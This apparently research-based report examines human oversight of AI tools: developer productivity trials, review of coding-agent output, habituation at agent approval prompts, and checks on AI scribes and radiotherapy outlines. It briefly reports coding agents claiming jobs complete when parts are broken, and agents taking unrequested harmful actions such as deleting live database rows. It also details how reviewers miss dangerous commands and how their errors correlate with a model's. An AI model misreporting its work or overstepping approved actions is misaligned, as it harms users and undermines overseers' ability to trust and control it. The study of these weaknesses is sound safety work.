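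Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and they had to read or test many of the others before rejecting them. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code himself.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. Two were that the AI was unreliable and that it did worse in large, complicated projects. Another was that the developers already knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. They slowed down more on tasks where they had rated themselves as experts, whereas one who was using a feature for the first time thought AI had saved him three hours. Developers also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One explained that the model had no information about an odd case in older data that meant a particular line had to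 stay.

The fifth explanation was over-optimism. Developers could always choose not to use AI, but they kept using it because they thought it was helping when it was slowing them down.

The researchers also looked for faults in the trial itself and for other ways in which AI might have cost time. These are some of the possibilities they considered:

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Researchers' view |
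|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their hours | Recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from reported hours on the same tasks | Unlikely |
| They used AI when it was banned | 3 cases in 54 recordings | Unlikely |
| They were not used to Cursor | Those with similar editors in both conditions still slowed down by 24% | Unlikely |
| They lacked practice with AI | No clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor | Unclear |
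| AI tempted them to do more than the task required | Those who reported this slowed down less than the others | Unclear |
| AI code needed more correction after review | 15 minutes on average, against 9 without AI, a difference that could be chance | Unclear |
| They accepted slower work because it was easier | Mixed accounts, but 69% kept using Cursor afterwards | Unclear |

Sixteen developers are too few to settle most of these points, and one person's data can change the smaller comparisons, such as the one on practice with the tool. Only one developer seemed to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and he was about 25 per cent faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had also passed 50 hours. Adding his tasks reduced the apparent speed-up to roughly zero.

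Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other developers, smaller projects or later models. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant who works on the LessWrong forum's code remarked that models had already become much more capable since he took part that February.

### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This had been less of a problem in the first experiment.

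The experiment still produced data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so the raw figures are compatible with no effect. METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates probably understate the speedup.

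One good reason to think so is that the most enthusiastic AI users were the most likely to refuse to take part. Every participant had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and people who expect AI to save them a lot of time lose the most by agreeing to that. If they also gain the most from AI, the trial measured AI's effect on the people it helps least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusal more common.

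Those who did join chose which tasks to submit. Between 30 and 50 per cent told METR that they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25 per cent. If the developer holds back the five tasks that suit AI, the trial will show no saving. Real developers held back only some such tasks, so the bias was smaller than this. One of them, though, described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

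A similar problem arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandon the long tasks, the ones that remain in the group without AI will be unusually quick, and AI will look less useful.

Coding agents made it hard to count the hours a job took. A coding agent is an AI tool that can read files, edit them and run commands over many steps without further instructions. Suppose a developer gives an agent a job, spends 40 minutes on something else, and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. If he reports an hour, that includes 40 minutes of other work, and AI looks slower than it was. If he reports only 20 minutes, he may leave out the effort of switching between jobs, which would make AI look faster than it was. METR considered this error less serious than the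 people and tasks missing from its data.

All of this assumes that developers can tell which tasks suit AI. The first trial offers some support for this, even though its developers were wrong about AI's average effect. They still had some sense of where AI would help most, since it did not slow them down on the tasks for which they forecast the largest savings.

The later data suggest the same. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, found a speed-up of 6 per cent across the whole sample, with 12 per cent for tasks on which developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5 per cent for the others. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable part of the sample, which gave a speed-up of about 20 per cent. TFD offers this figure as an illustration,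 not a best guess, and the data cannot establish the speed-up on tasks that nobody submitted.

### What has METR found since?

METR has turned to other kinds of evidence, though none directly replaces the trial. From February to April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers, about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When asked about value, the median respondent said their work was 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording.

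The two answers can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but without AI, the researcher might sensibly have skipped the dashboard.

METR has doubts about the size of even the lower figures. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, though METR concedes that it may instead have made them too pessimistic. Respondents also thought AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the earlier trial was finding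 a slowdown among a different group of developers.

Logs remove the need to rely on developers' memory, but they don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. In a February note, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks without AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken between about 1.5 and 13 times as long, but the author believes that the real gain in productivity was substantially lower. According to Epoch AI, a research group that made similar estimates for people who work on OpenAI's Codex, this is because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different, rather than producing the same output more slowly.

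In November, METR published two further studies. For one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The study is important evidence about AI research, but a company's rate of progress can't be converted into hours saved by a developer.

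The other study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), solves the problem of refusal by letting everybody use AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and because nobody worked without AI, it can't show how either model compares with working by hand.

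The evidence from 2026 therefore points towards a speed-up for many developers, but nobody has a reliable figure for its size.

### Reading the code

AI can write code in seconds, but somebody still has to check whether it is right. In the 2025 trial, 75 per cent of developers said they read every line the AI wrote. All said they had to modify its code, and 56 per cent often made major changes. They were maintaining projects with strict standards, so they were probably more careful than most.

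They also used agents less than developers do now. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents between August and October 2025. Nine of them reviewed every change the agent made, usually by reading the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. When they found something wrong, five told the agent to fix it and four fixed it by hand. One of those four said this saved having to explain everything again later.

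Three others, all doing unfamiliar work, did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and tried out the finished program, and one used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program as it runs. (The last of the 13 wrote the code himself and used AI only for explanations.) Trying out a program makes sense for someone who would struggle to judge its code, but it reveals only the faults that show up during the trial. Developers may therefore be least protected against hidden mistakes when the work is unfamiliar.

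The developers also limited how much they had to check at once. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The group's median was 1.8 steps per prompt. Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, who on average reported modifying the agent's code about half the time. They recruited these developers through AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts.

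Some developers checked less closely. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), another study of developers working with an agent, found that they asked it to run tests in 16 per cent of their prompts and to explain its changes in 11 per cent. After 23 per cent of prompts, developers were satisfied with what the agent had told them and didn't verify the changes or explanations further.

### When the agent works for longer

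Agents have since become much more common. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31 per cent of developers said they used agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59 per cent did, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026).

Agents also take many actions between human instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used its own model to classify the decisions. Still, on these figures, developers are left to check many choices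 they did not make.

Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 how they reviewed the results:

| Method of checking | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Read the diffs | 56% |
| Focus on understanding the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Rely on another developer | 21% |
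| Rely on another AI tool | 12% |

Just over half of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 69 per cent agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. At least a fifth must have given both answers.

In early 2025, 75 per cent of respondents read every line of AI-written code, and in 2026, 52 per cent carefully reviewed most or all of it. The questions and the people differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with a shift from reading every line to checking whether the code as a whole does what the developer asked for. That takes less time, but 51 per cent of Wu's respondents found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. And 41 per cent often had agents report that a job was complete when parts were missing or broken, so the agent's report is a poor substitute for checking.

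Surprisingly few developers relied on automated tests, which can check a large change as easily as a small one. One reason to be cautious about relying on these tests is that agents often write them as well as the code. Huang and colleagues observed one developer who had the agent write tests for every change. If an agent misunderstands the task, it may write a test that checks for the wrong behavior, and the developer will see the test pass.

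Wu and colleagues discarded most of the 583 responses they received, largely because people had answered implausibly fast, so these percentages are a rough guide. Developers also have to approve some of an agent's actions while it works, and even those who check the code carefully can approve these actions carelessly.

### Who reviews the extra code?

In most companies a colleague has to approve new code as well, and AI appears to have made that job harder. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments about AI-written code than about human-written code. When AI reviewed code, over 95 per cent of its comments dealt with defects or improvements, whereas human reviewers also asked what the code was meant to do, discussed testing and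 passed on what they knew about the project.

This could explain why companies see less benefit from AI than their developers do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools at different times with those that had not yet adopted them. After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests. They completed only slightly more pieces of work, and that increase could have been chance. The data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent.

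Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision. The method assumes that the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths, and a count of completed work can miss some of the ways a firm benefits. Even so, the figures suggest that extra work for reviewers offsets some of the time developers save when writing code. A developer who correctly reports that a task took less of his own time could therefore still misjudge how much time the company saved.

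### How could they not have noticed?

That explanation doesn't apply to the developers in the 2025 trial, because the researchers measured the developers' own hours. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't generally bad at estimating time. They knew which tasks would be long and had some idea of where AI would help. But they misjudged how long a task would have taken under the other condition, with or without AI, which they never saw because nobody does the same task under both conditions.

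Hollnagel's claim that people soon notice when their own work differs from what they imagined is only partly true of developers using AI. A developer who plans to finish by noon and is still working at two will notice the delay. But he can easily conclude that the task was harder than it looked and that without AI he would have worked until four, and nothing that happens during the day will show him otherwise.

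Developers may also mistake ease for speed, so when asked how much time they saved, they may be reporting how tired they feel. One participant said that tasks with AI felt like less effort, and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. Among Wu's respondents, 83 per cent said that agents had reduced their workload, although half of the whole sample both said this and found at least five kinds of supervision very demanding. Less effort is still a benefit, and may be a good enough reason to keep using a tool.

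Nobody knows how much developers misjudge the effect of current tools on their speed. When METR published its survey in May, it knew of only one study that had compared developers' estimates with measured times for the same people, its own 2025 trial. Even if AI now saves developers a good deal of time, as they believe, they could still be wrong about how much. A manager who bases deadlines on their estimates may leave too little time for checking the code.

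## Which required checks fade, and which unofficial ones appear?

Until August 2026, the coding agent Claude Code by default required the user's permission before each action, such as running a command or changing a file. This is one of the few built-in checks whose use anyone has counted.

### Approving commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, but only 61 per cent of the plans Claude presents for a piece of work.

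The 97 per cent approval rate for commands doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and somebody who read every one would also approve nearly all of them. Developers may also reject a plan because they would do the job differently rather than because they see danger. The comparison does show that they engage with plans, which presumably come less often and concern things they already have opinions about.

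The users' settings are stronger evidence, because they show people deciding in advance not to look. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent had a rule that was nearly as broad, such as one permitting any Python program. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so a developer who only wanted to stop being asked about test scripts may have allowed far more than that. Twenty-five per cent of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

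Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when they had already seen 50 or more prompts.

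This fall looks like habituation, the tendency to respond less and less to a repeated signal that never matters. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures for early and late commands come from different people. Unless the position of the command was random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Habituation within a session also explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83 per cent of testers missed the command even when it came early. These testers may have brought the habit from earlier work, or they may not have cared much because they were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk.

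Anthropic compared people with its own automated reviewer and published the result in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. The count may well be right, but a company that wants to replace prompts has a reason to choose a test that people will fail. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the code editor Cursor, agree that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, though they were also launching a replacement for prompts.

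A hypothetical example shows why careful reading is hard to keep up. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading each one properly takes ten seconds. She will see a dangerous command about once every two working weeks, after nearly three hours of reading. Reading the other 999 prompts will have made no difference to the result.

### Neglect, or another way to supervise?

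Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) had already found that people are less likely to approve each of an agent's actions individually as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

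Anthropic interprets this as a change in people's strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since interruptions nearly doubled but about 91 per cent of turns still ran without one.

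Part of the increase may be unrelated to vigilance. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, whereas somebody who has switched the prompts off can object only by interrupting. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered new users towards approving each action. The analysis covered people who signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

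For safety, the reasons users interrupt an agent matter more than how often they do it. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and danger was not among the five most common reasons. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other three reasons were that users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

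Interrupting an AI tool seems to be a good way to keep its work on course. It may even be better than approving steps one at a time, because the user can judge where the work is heading. But it is a poor substitute for an approval prompt when a command does immediate damage, such as deleting a folder before the user can stop it.

Whether switching off the prompts is neglect depends largely on what the agent can reach. If a developer runs it on a spare copy of a project, with no passwords or customer data, that isolation takes the place of the check. Switching off the prompts on a machine connected to the company's live database removes the check without replacing it. Both sessions count as automatic approval in Anthropic's figures.

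### Reading what the AI scribe wrote

Doctors have a similar job when they use an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on these tools, found that the documents all make the clinician's verification the central safeguard but differ on what that means. One requires the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete".

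In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) analysed 162 threads from 2023 to 2025 in four medical communities on Reddit, where clinicians discussed AI scribes. One contributor still reviewed every note for mistakes, missing details and missing dates. Another had to correct "he" and "she" throughout the note because the scribe often confused male and female patients. Several trimmed histories that were too long, and one preferred trimming to getting a shorter draft that might leave out something important.

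Others admitted that the review doesn't always happen, though one of them said that every note needs a careful one. Another blamed a system that discourages proofreading by putting productivity above everything else. A third said that AI notes saved time when accepted as they were, though they were not as good as the clinician's own dictated notes. For that clinician, the tool's benefit depended partly on skipping the check that is supposed to make it safe.

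Nobody can verify that these contributors were clinicians, and the researchers searched for discussions of errors, so the study doesn't show how common any of this is. But people may admit things to strangers on Reddit that they would not tell an employer.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 identified clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, most of them frequent users of one commercial scribe. They had learned where its drafts tend to go wrong:

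| Weakness | Example | What clinicians do |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing up people | A spouse's transplant appears in the patient's history | Correct or delete it |
| Mishearing | The name of an uncommon drug comes out wrong | Correct the name |
| Overstating certainty | A possible diagnosis becomes a definite one | Add "likely" or "low suspicion" |
| Leaving out negatives | The draft omits symptoms that the patient denied having | Put them back |
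| Missing gestures | The patient points to a rash without saying where it is | Name the place aloud during the visit |

Some clinicians tried to prevent errors in the scribe's notes instead of catching them afterwards. They described an examination aloud while performing it, or summarised the plan at the end of the visit so that the scribe would record it properly. Guo and colleagues warn that using more medical jargon for the scribe's benefit could confuse the patient.

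Clinicians' accounts of what they correct may not match the edits they make most often. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a companion study at the same institution, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes and coded 713 edits. Forty per cent involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30 per cent symptoms and 27 per cent medication. Only 4 per cent changed how certain a statement sounded, although more than half of the interviewed clinicians had described making such changes. A rare edit can still be important, and the two studies did not cover exactly the same tools and people. Clinicians may remember the corrections that worry them most, or they may miss many overconfident statements. Nobody checked the final notes against recordings of the visits, so the edits can't show which explanation is right.

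Some errors are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a report that the patient was having no fun. A wrong but plausible dose is harder to spot. Omissions can be harder still, according to the review *For the record*, because the reader has to notice what is missing. A doctor who has learned to look for wrong pronouns can correct them all and still sign a note that leaves out an allergy.

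Colleagues pass on some of this knowledge. One Reddit contributor said informatics experts in their group had taught the others how to get good results from the AI. Another explained that one scribe's "copy" button spoiled the formatting, but selecting the text by hand preserved it. At Irvine, clinicians found the official training generic, and one said the limited guidance left people to learn by trial and error. Guo and colleagues recommend that hospitals teach clinicians a fixed routine that starts with the riskiest details, such as drug doses and patient identifiers, rather than just telling them to "review the draft".

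### Checking organs before radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the healthy organs near a tumour on up to a hundred slices of a CT scan, so that the treatment plan can limit the radiation those organs receive. One clinical scientist estimated that doing this by hand takes between half an hour and two hours per patient. AI tools now produce the first draft in minutes. Staff review it, and the oncologist remains responsible for approving the result.

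Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 staff at five cancer centres in England's National Health Service (NHS) for *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*. Most had drawn outlines by hand before the AI tools arrived, and knew to be suspicious of the tools' outlines of the pelvis and of patients whose anatomy had changed after surgery. At one centre, where a doctor likes to treat some patients lying face down, a radiographer had learned that the tool swaps left and right for these patients and sometimes draws the top of the thigh bone outside the body. Staff said that they reviewed AI outlines exactly as they would a colleague's, although no competent colleague would make that mistake.

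One oncologist estimated that about 75 per cent of the outlines needed no changes, 25 per cent needed small changes and about 2 per cent had to be redrawn from scratch. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) reports a greater need for editing. First reviewers at NHS departments judged that only 15.9 per cent of 396 sets of outlines needed no edits, while 64.4 per cent needed minor edits and about 20 per cent needed more. The oncologist may have been thinking of single organs rather than whole sets, or may not have counted small corrections as work. The suspicion about the pelvis is better supported, since outlines for prostate cancer were among those that needed the most editing.

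The check has also moved to different people. Oncologists had reviewed all the hand-drawn outlines in the study, but they were the first reviewers for only 38 per cent of the AI's outlines. Dosimetrists, who help plan the radiation dose, reviewed 43 per cent, and radiographers 14 per cent. Some departments had a second reviewer, who wanted changes in 42 per cent of the sets they scored. Reviewers evidently differ in what they notice or think is worth changing, so in a department with only one reviewer, the changes made depend partly on who that reviewer is.

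Senior staff pass on their judgement by making trainees outline organs by hand before they use the AI. A radiographer said that people have to "recognise when something's not right". This training is probably the best protection available, but it may be weakening, because a few of the junior staff interviewed had only ever outlined organs with AI.

Knowledge of a tool's quirks can also go out of date as soon as the tool changes. One department in Inverarity and colleagues' study had used three different tools in three consecutive years. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* describes a clinic that had to change vendors temporarily and immediately had to make more corrections, and more serious ones. Early on, staff there had also been confused about whether anyone had checked the AI's outlines before the plan was approved. They had also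 kept the tool's default name for a group of lymph nodes, which led to a lower planned dose, an error that checking only the outline's shape would not have caught.

### Why attention goes where it does

Habituation and informal checks may come from the same kind of learning. An operator who looks closely every day and finds nothing learns that looking is a waste of time. A doctor who finds a spouse's transplant in a patient's history learns to look for that mistake whenever a spouse is in the room. The doctor knows where to look and when, while a developer responding to the prompt has nothing particular to look for.

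This would help explain why checking seems to have held up better in medicine than at the permission prompt. Users refuse only 3 per cent of Claude Code's prompts, whereas reviewers in the NHS study wanted at least a small change in 84 per cent of the sets of outlines. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of AI scribes, cites a study that found at least one error in 70 per cent of draft notes. A doctor who reads the draft will therefore usually find something to correct. She also signs the note and may have to defend it later.

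People who often find errors in an AI draft can still miss others, because the draft also influences their judgment. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, studied patients with bladder cancer and found that the accuracy of the outlines after a doctor's review depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's draft. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* found that doctors agreed with each other more when they started from AI outlines. Such consistency is usually welcome, but it can also result from doctors leaving the same mistakes uncorrected.

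An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strongly AI suggestions can influence even very experienced radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. The drop was larger for inexperienced radiologists, from 80 to 20 per cent. The experiment can't show how much the first ten suggestions contributed to this effect, because all the radiologists saw them.

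People can also start an informal check because someone else warned them about a problem, but a warning doesn't give them the skill to act on it. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), five physicists at an American cancer centre reviewed 20 automated plans for treating prostate cancer. The researchers had deliberately entered a wrong dose or margin in five of the plans. The margin is a border of a few millimetres around the treatment target. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four, but they also wrongly flagged between 37 and 87 per cent of the plans whose margins were correct. They had measured the margins by hand or redrawn them in different software, and neither method was precise enough.

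In a later round, a physicist who had never flagged a wrong margin began to do so after the issue had come up. In a real clinic, that one conversation would have created a new informal check. But if most of its alarms were false, colleagues would soon learn to ignore them, as staff at Duke did with the sepsis pop-ups.

Better tools could weaken checks in a similar way. In the NHS study, none of the breast cancer outlines needed more than minor edits. A reviewer who checks these all day is already more like the developer at the permission prompt than a colleague who checks head and neck outlines is. She will have less reason to look as the software improves.

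## Which hazards do these adaptations reveal?

The habits that operators develop around an AI tool become dangerous only when they contradict one of the six assumptions about operators in design analyses and vendor documents: that they see every output, have time to judge it, judge it independently, can override it freely, act on it themselves, and report deviations. For example, a reviewer who looks less closely because the tool is usually right creates a hazard only if someone still relies on her to look closely.

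### Unopened advice and unread drafts

Doctors became less likely to open SHAKED, the emergency department tool, with each hour of a shift. A hospital that counts on it to catch missed diagnoses might therefore have the least protection when doctors are most tired. Late in a shift, a doctor could miss a diagnosis, not open the tool that might have suggested it, and send the patient home. An average usage figure would hide the decline in use. This harm is an inference. The evaluation detected no adverse events, although a study of 1,138 patients could easily miss a rare one.

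Lack of time has a similar effect. In a full clinic, clinicians have more alerts and drafts to check and less time for each, so their checking becomes less thorough when more of it is needed. If an AI scribe's draft omits an allergy and the clinician signs it unread, a colleague may later rely on the record and prescribe a drug that harms the patient. Contributors to the Reddit threads about AI scribes reported omissions and skipped reading, but the injury to the patient is again an inference.

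*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but can't exercise independent judgement in practice. It recommends that organisations check whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. A clinician's signature on a note doesn't show that any of these were in place, or that the clinician read the draft.

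### What gets past the reviewer?

Suppose a coding agent proposes one dangerous action in every 10,000, and a company's risk analysis assumes that the developer who approves its actions will catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. The number that gets through is:

dangerous actions × (1 − catch rate)

In 100,000 actions, ten are dangerous and the analysis expects one to get through. Anthropic's test with planted commands, in which most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous one, gives much lower catch rates:

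| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Dangerous actions that get through, per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | The assumption in the example | 1.0 |
| 17% | Testers early in a session | 8.3 |
| 13.6% | All testers | 8.6 |
| 5% | Testers who had seen 50 or more prompts | 9.5 |

If a company's 1,000 developers each approved 100 actions a day, they would approve 100,000 in total. The company would expect one dangerous action to get through each day but would get eight or nine.

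Developers working on their own projects may be more careful than the testers. But even if they caught half of the dangerous actions, the number they missed would be five times the number expected in the analysis.

There is some evidence of actual harm. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. A language model graded the sessions, and because flagged sessions are not typical, the figure isn't a rate for ordinary use. The figure also doesn't show whether users had stopped reading the approval prompts, so the link between habituation and the harm remains an inference.

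### When the model and the reviewer miss the same things

The calculation is correct only if the catch rate applies to the dangerous actions that this model proposes. An analyst may have only a figure for reviewers' general accuracy. Using that figure assumes that the model's errors and the reviewer's are independent, meaning that a reviewer is no more likely to make a mistake when the model has made one.

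*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example where a researcher identifies 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant identifies 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, both miss 6 per cent of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). But if the assistant finds only hazards that the researcher also finds, together they miss 20 per cent, the same as the researcher alone. The paper's case for combining people and AI depends on their errors being only weakly correlated.

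In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much human and AI errors overlap. They gave 3,957 questions to AI models and to 416 people recruited online. Each question asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive, or whether a statement was true. The combined answers of groups of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3 per cent.

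If people's errors had been independent of Sonnet's, both would have been wrong on about 13 per cent of the questions. They were actually both wrong on 22 per cent, because people were right on only 36.7 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong.

Showing people the AI's suggestions made the overlap larger. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent, but on the questions that Sonnet got wrong it fell to 20.6 per cent. People and Sonnet were then both wrong on about 28 per cent of all questions. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the reviewers had become much less likely to correct the model.

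The suggestions were up to three possible answers with short reasons, shown in random order, and people could not see which one the model had ranked first. They still usually missed the right answer when it was on the list but the model had not ranked it first. On the questions about deception, people who picked an answer from the list in such cases chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time.

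Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that both people and models often get wrong, so everyday error rates should be lower. They also warn that comparisons between people with and without assistance are observational. The results don't imply that a second AI model would be a better reviewer, because two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's.

One result lends some support to assuming a 90 per cent catch rate. When asked directly whether an agent's detailed plan was safe, the groups of three recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans without assistance and 81.2 per cent with the list of suggestions. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, were working on something else when a single dangerous command appeared. People can evidently recognise danger when that is their whole task, but an analyst can't assume that they will do as well in the middle of other work.

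Errors can coincide even when no one influences anyone else. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an older finding by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson that programming teams working separately still make correlated mistakes. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The paper concludes that whether a particular person's errors are independent of a particular model's needs to be measured, and that a badly organised review can easily destroy that independence.

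In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. The testers caught only six of those 116, about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of the commands the reviewer caught. Six is a small number, so the measurement is rough, but it suggests that a person who checks what an automated filter has let through may be less useful than their overall catch rate implies.

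### When overriding costs too much

Operators may follow an instruction against their own judgement if refusing it is likely to cause them trouble. A hotline worker in Allegheny County may doubt a high score but still send an investigator to the family because she expects to have to defend an override. Part of this sequence is documented. Workers sent investigators in 57 per cent of the cases in which the mandatory label appeared by mistake. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, and the researchers did not measure how unnecessary investigations affected the rest.

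Operators can also follow an instruction in a way that replaces one risk with another. The Shucle driver who sped to make up for delays lowered the risk of arriving late but raised the risk of a crash, which could also hurt pedestrians and other drivers. Sohn and colleagues describe drivers as taking personal risks to make up for delays the system caused, but they report no crashes, so the harm is inferred from one driver's admission.

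An analyst studying the routing software could easily miss this hazard. They would probably treat a late arrival as the failure and the driver as someone who carries out the route. The vehicle would arrive on time by the planned route, so they would see no failure. To find the hazard, they would have to ask how the driver made up six minutes.

### Work credited to the software

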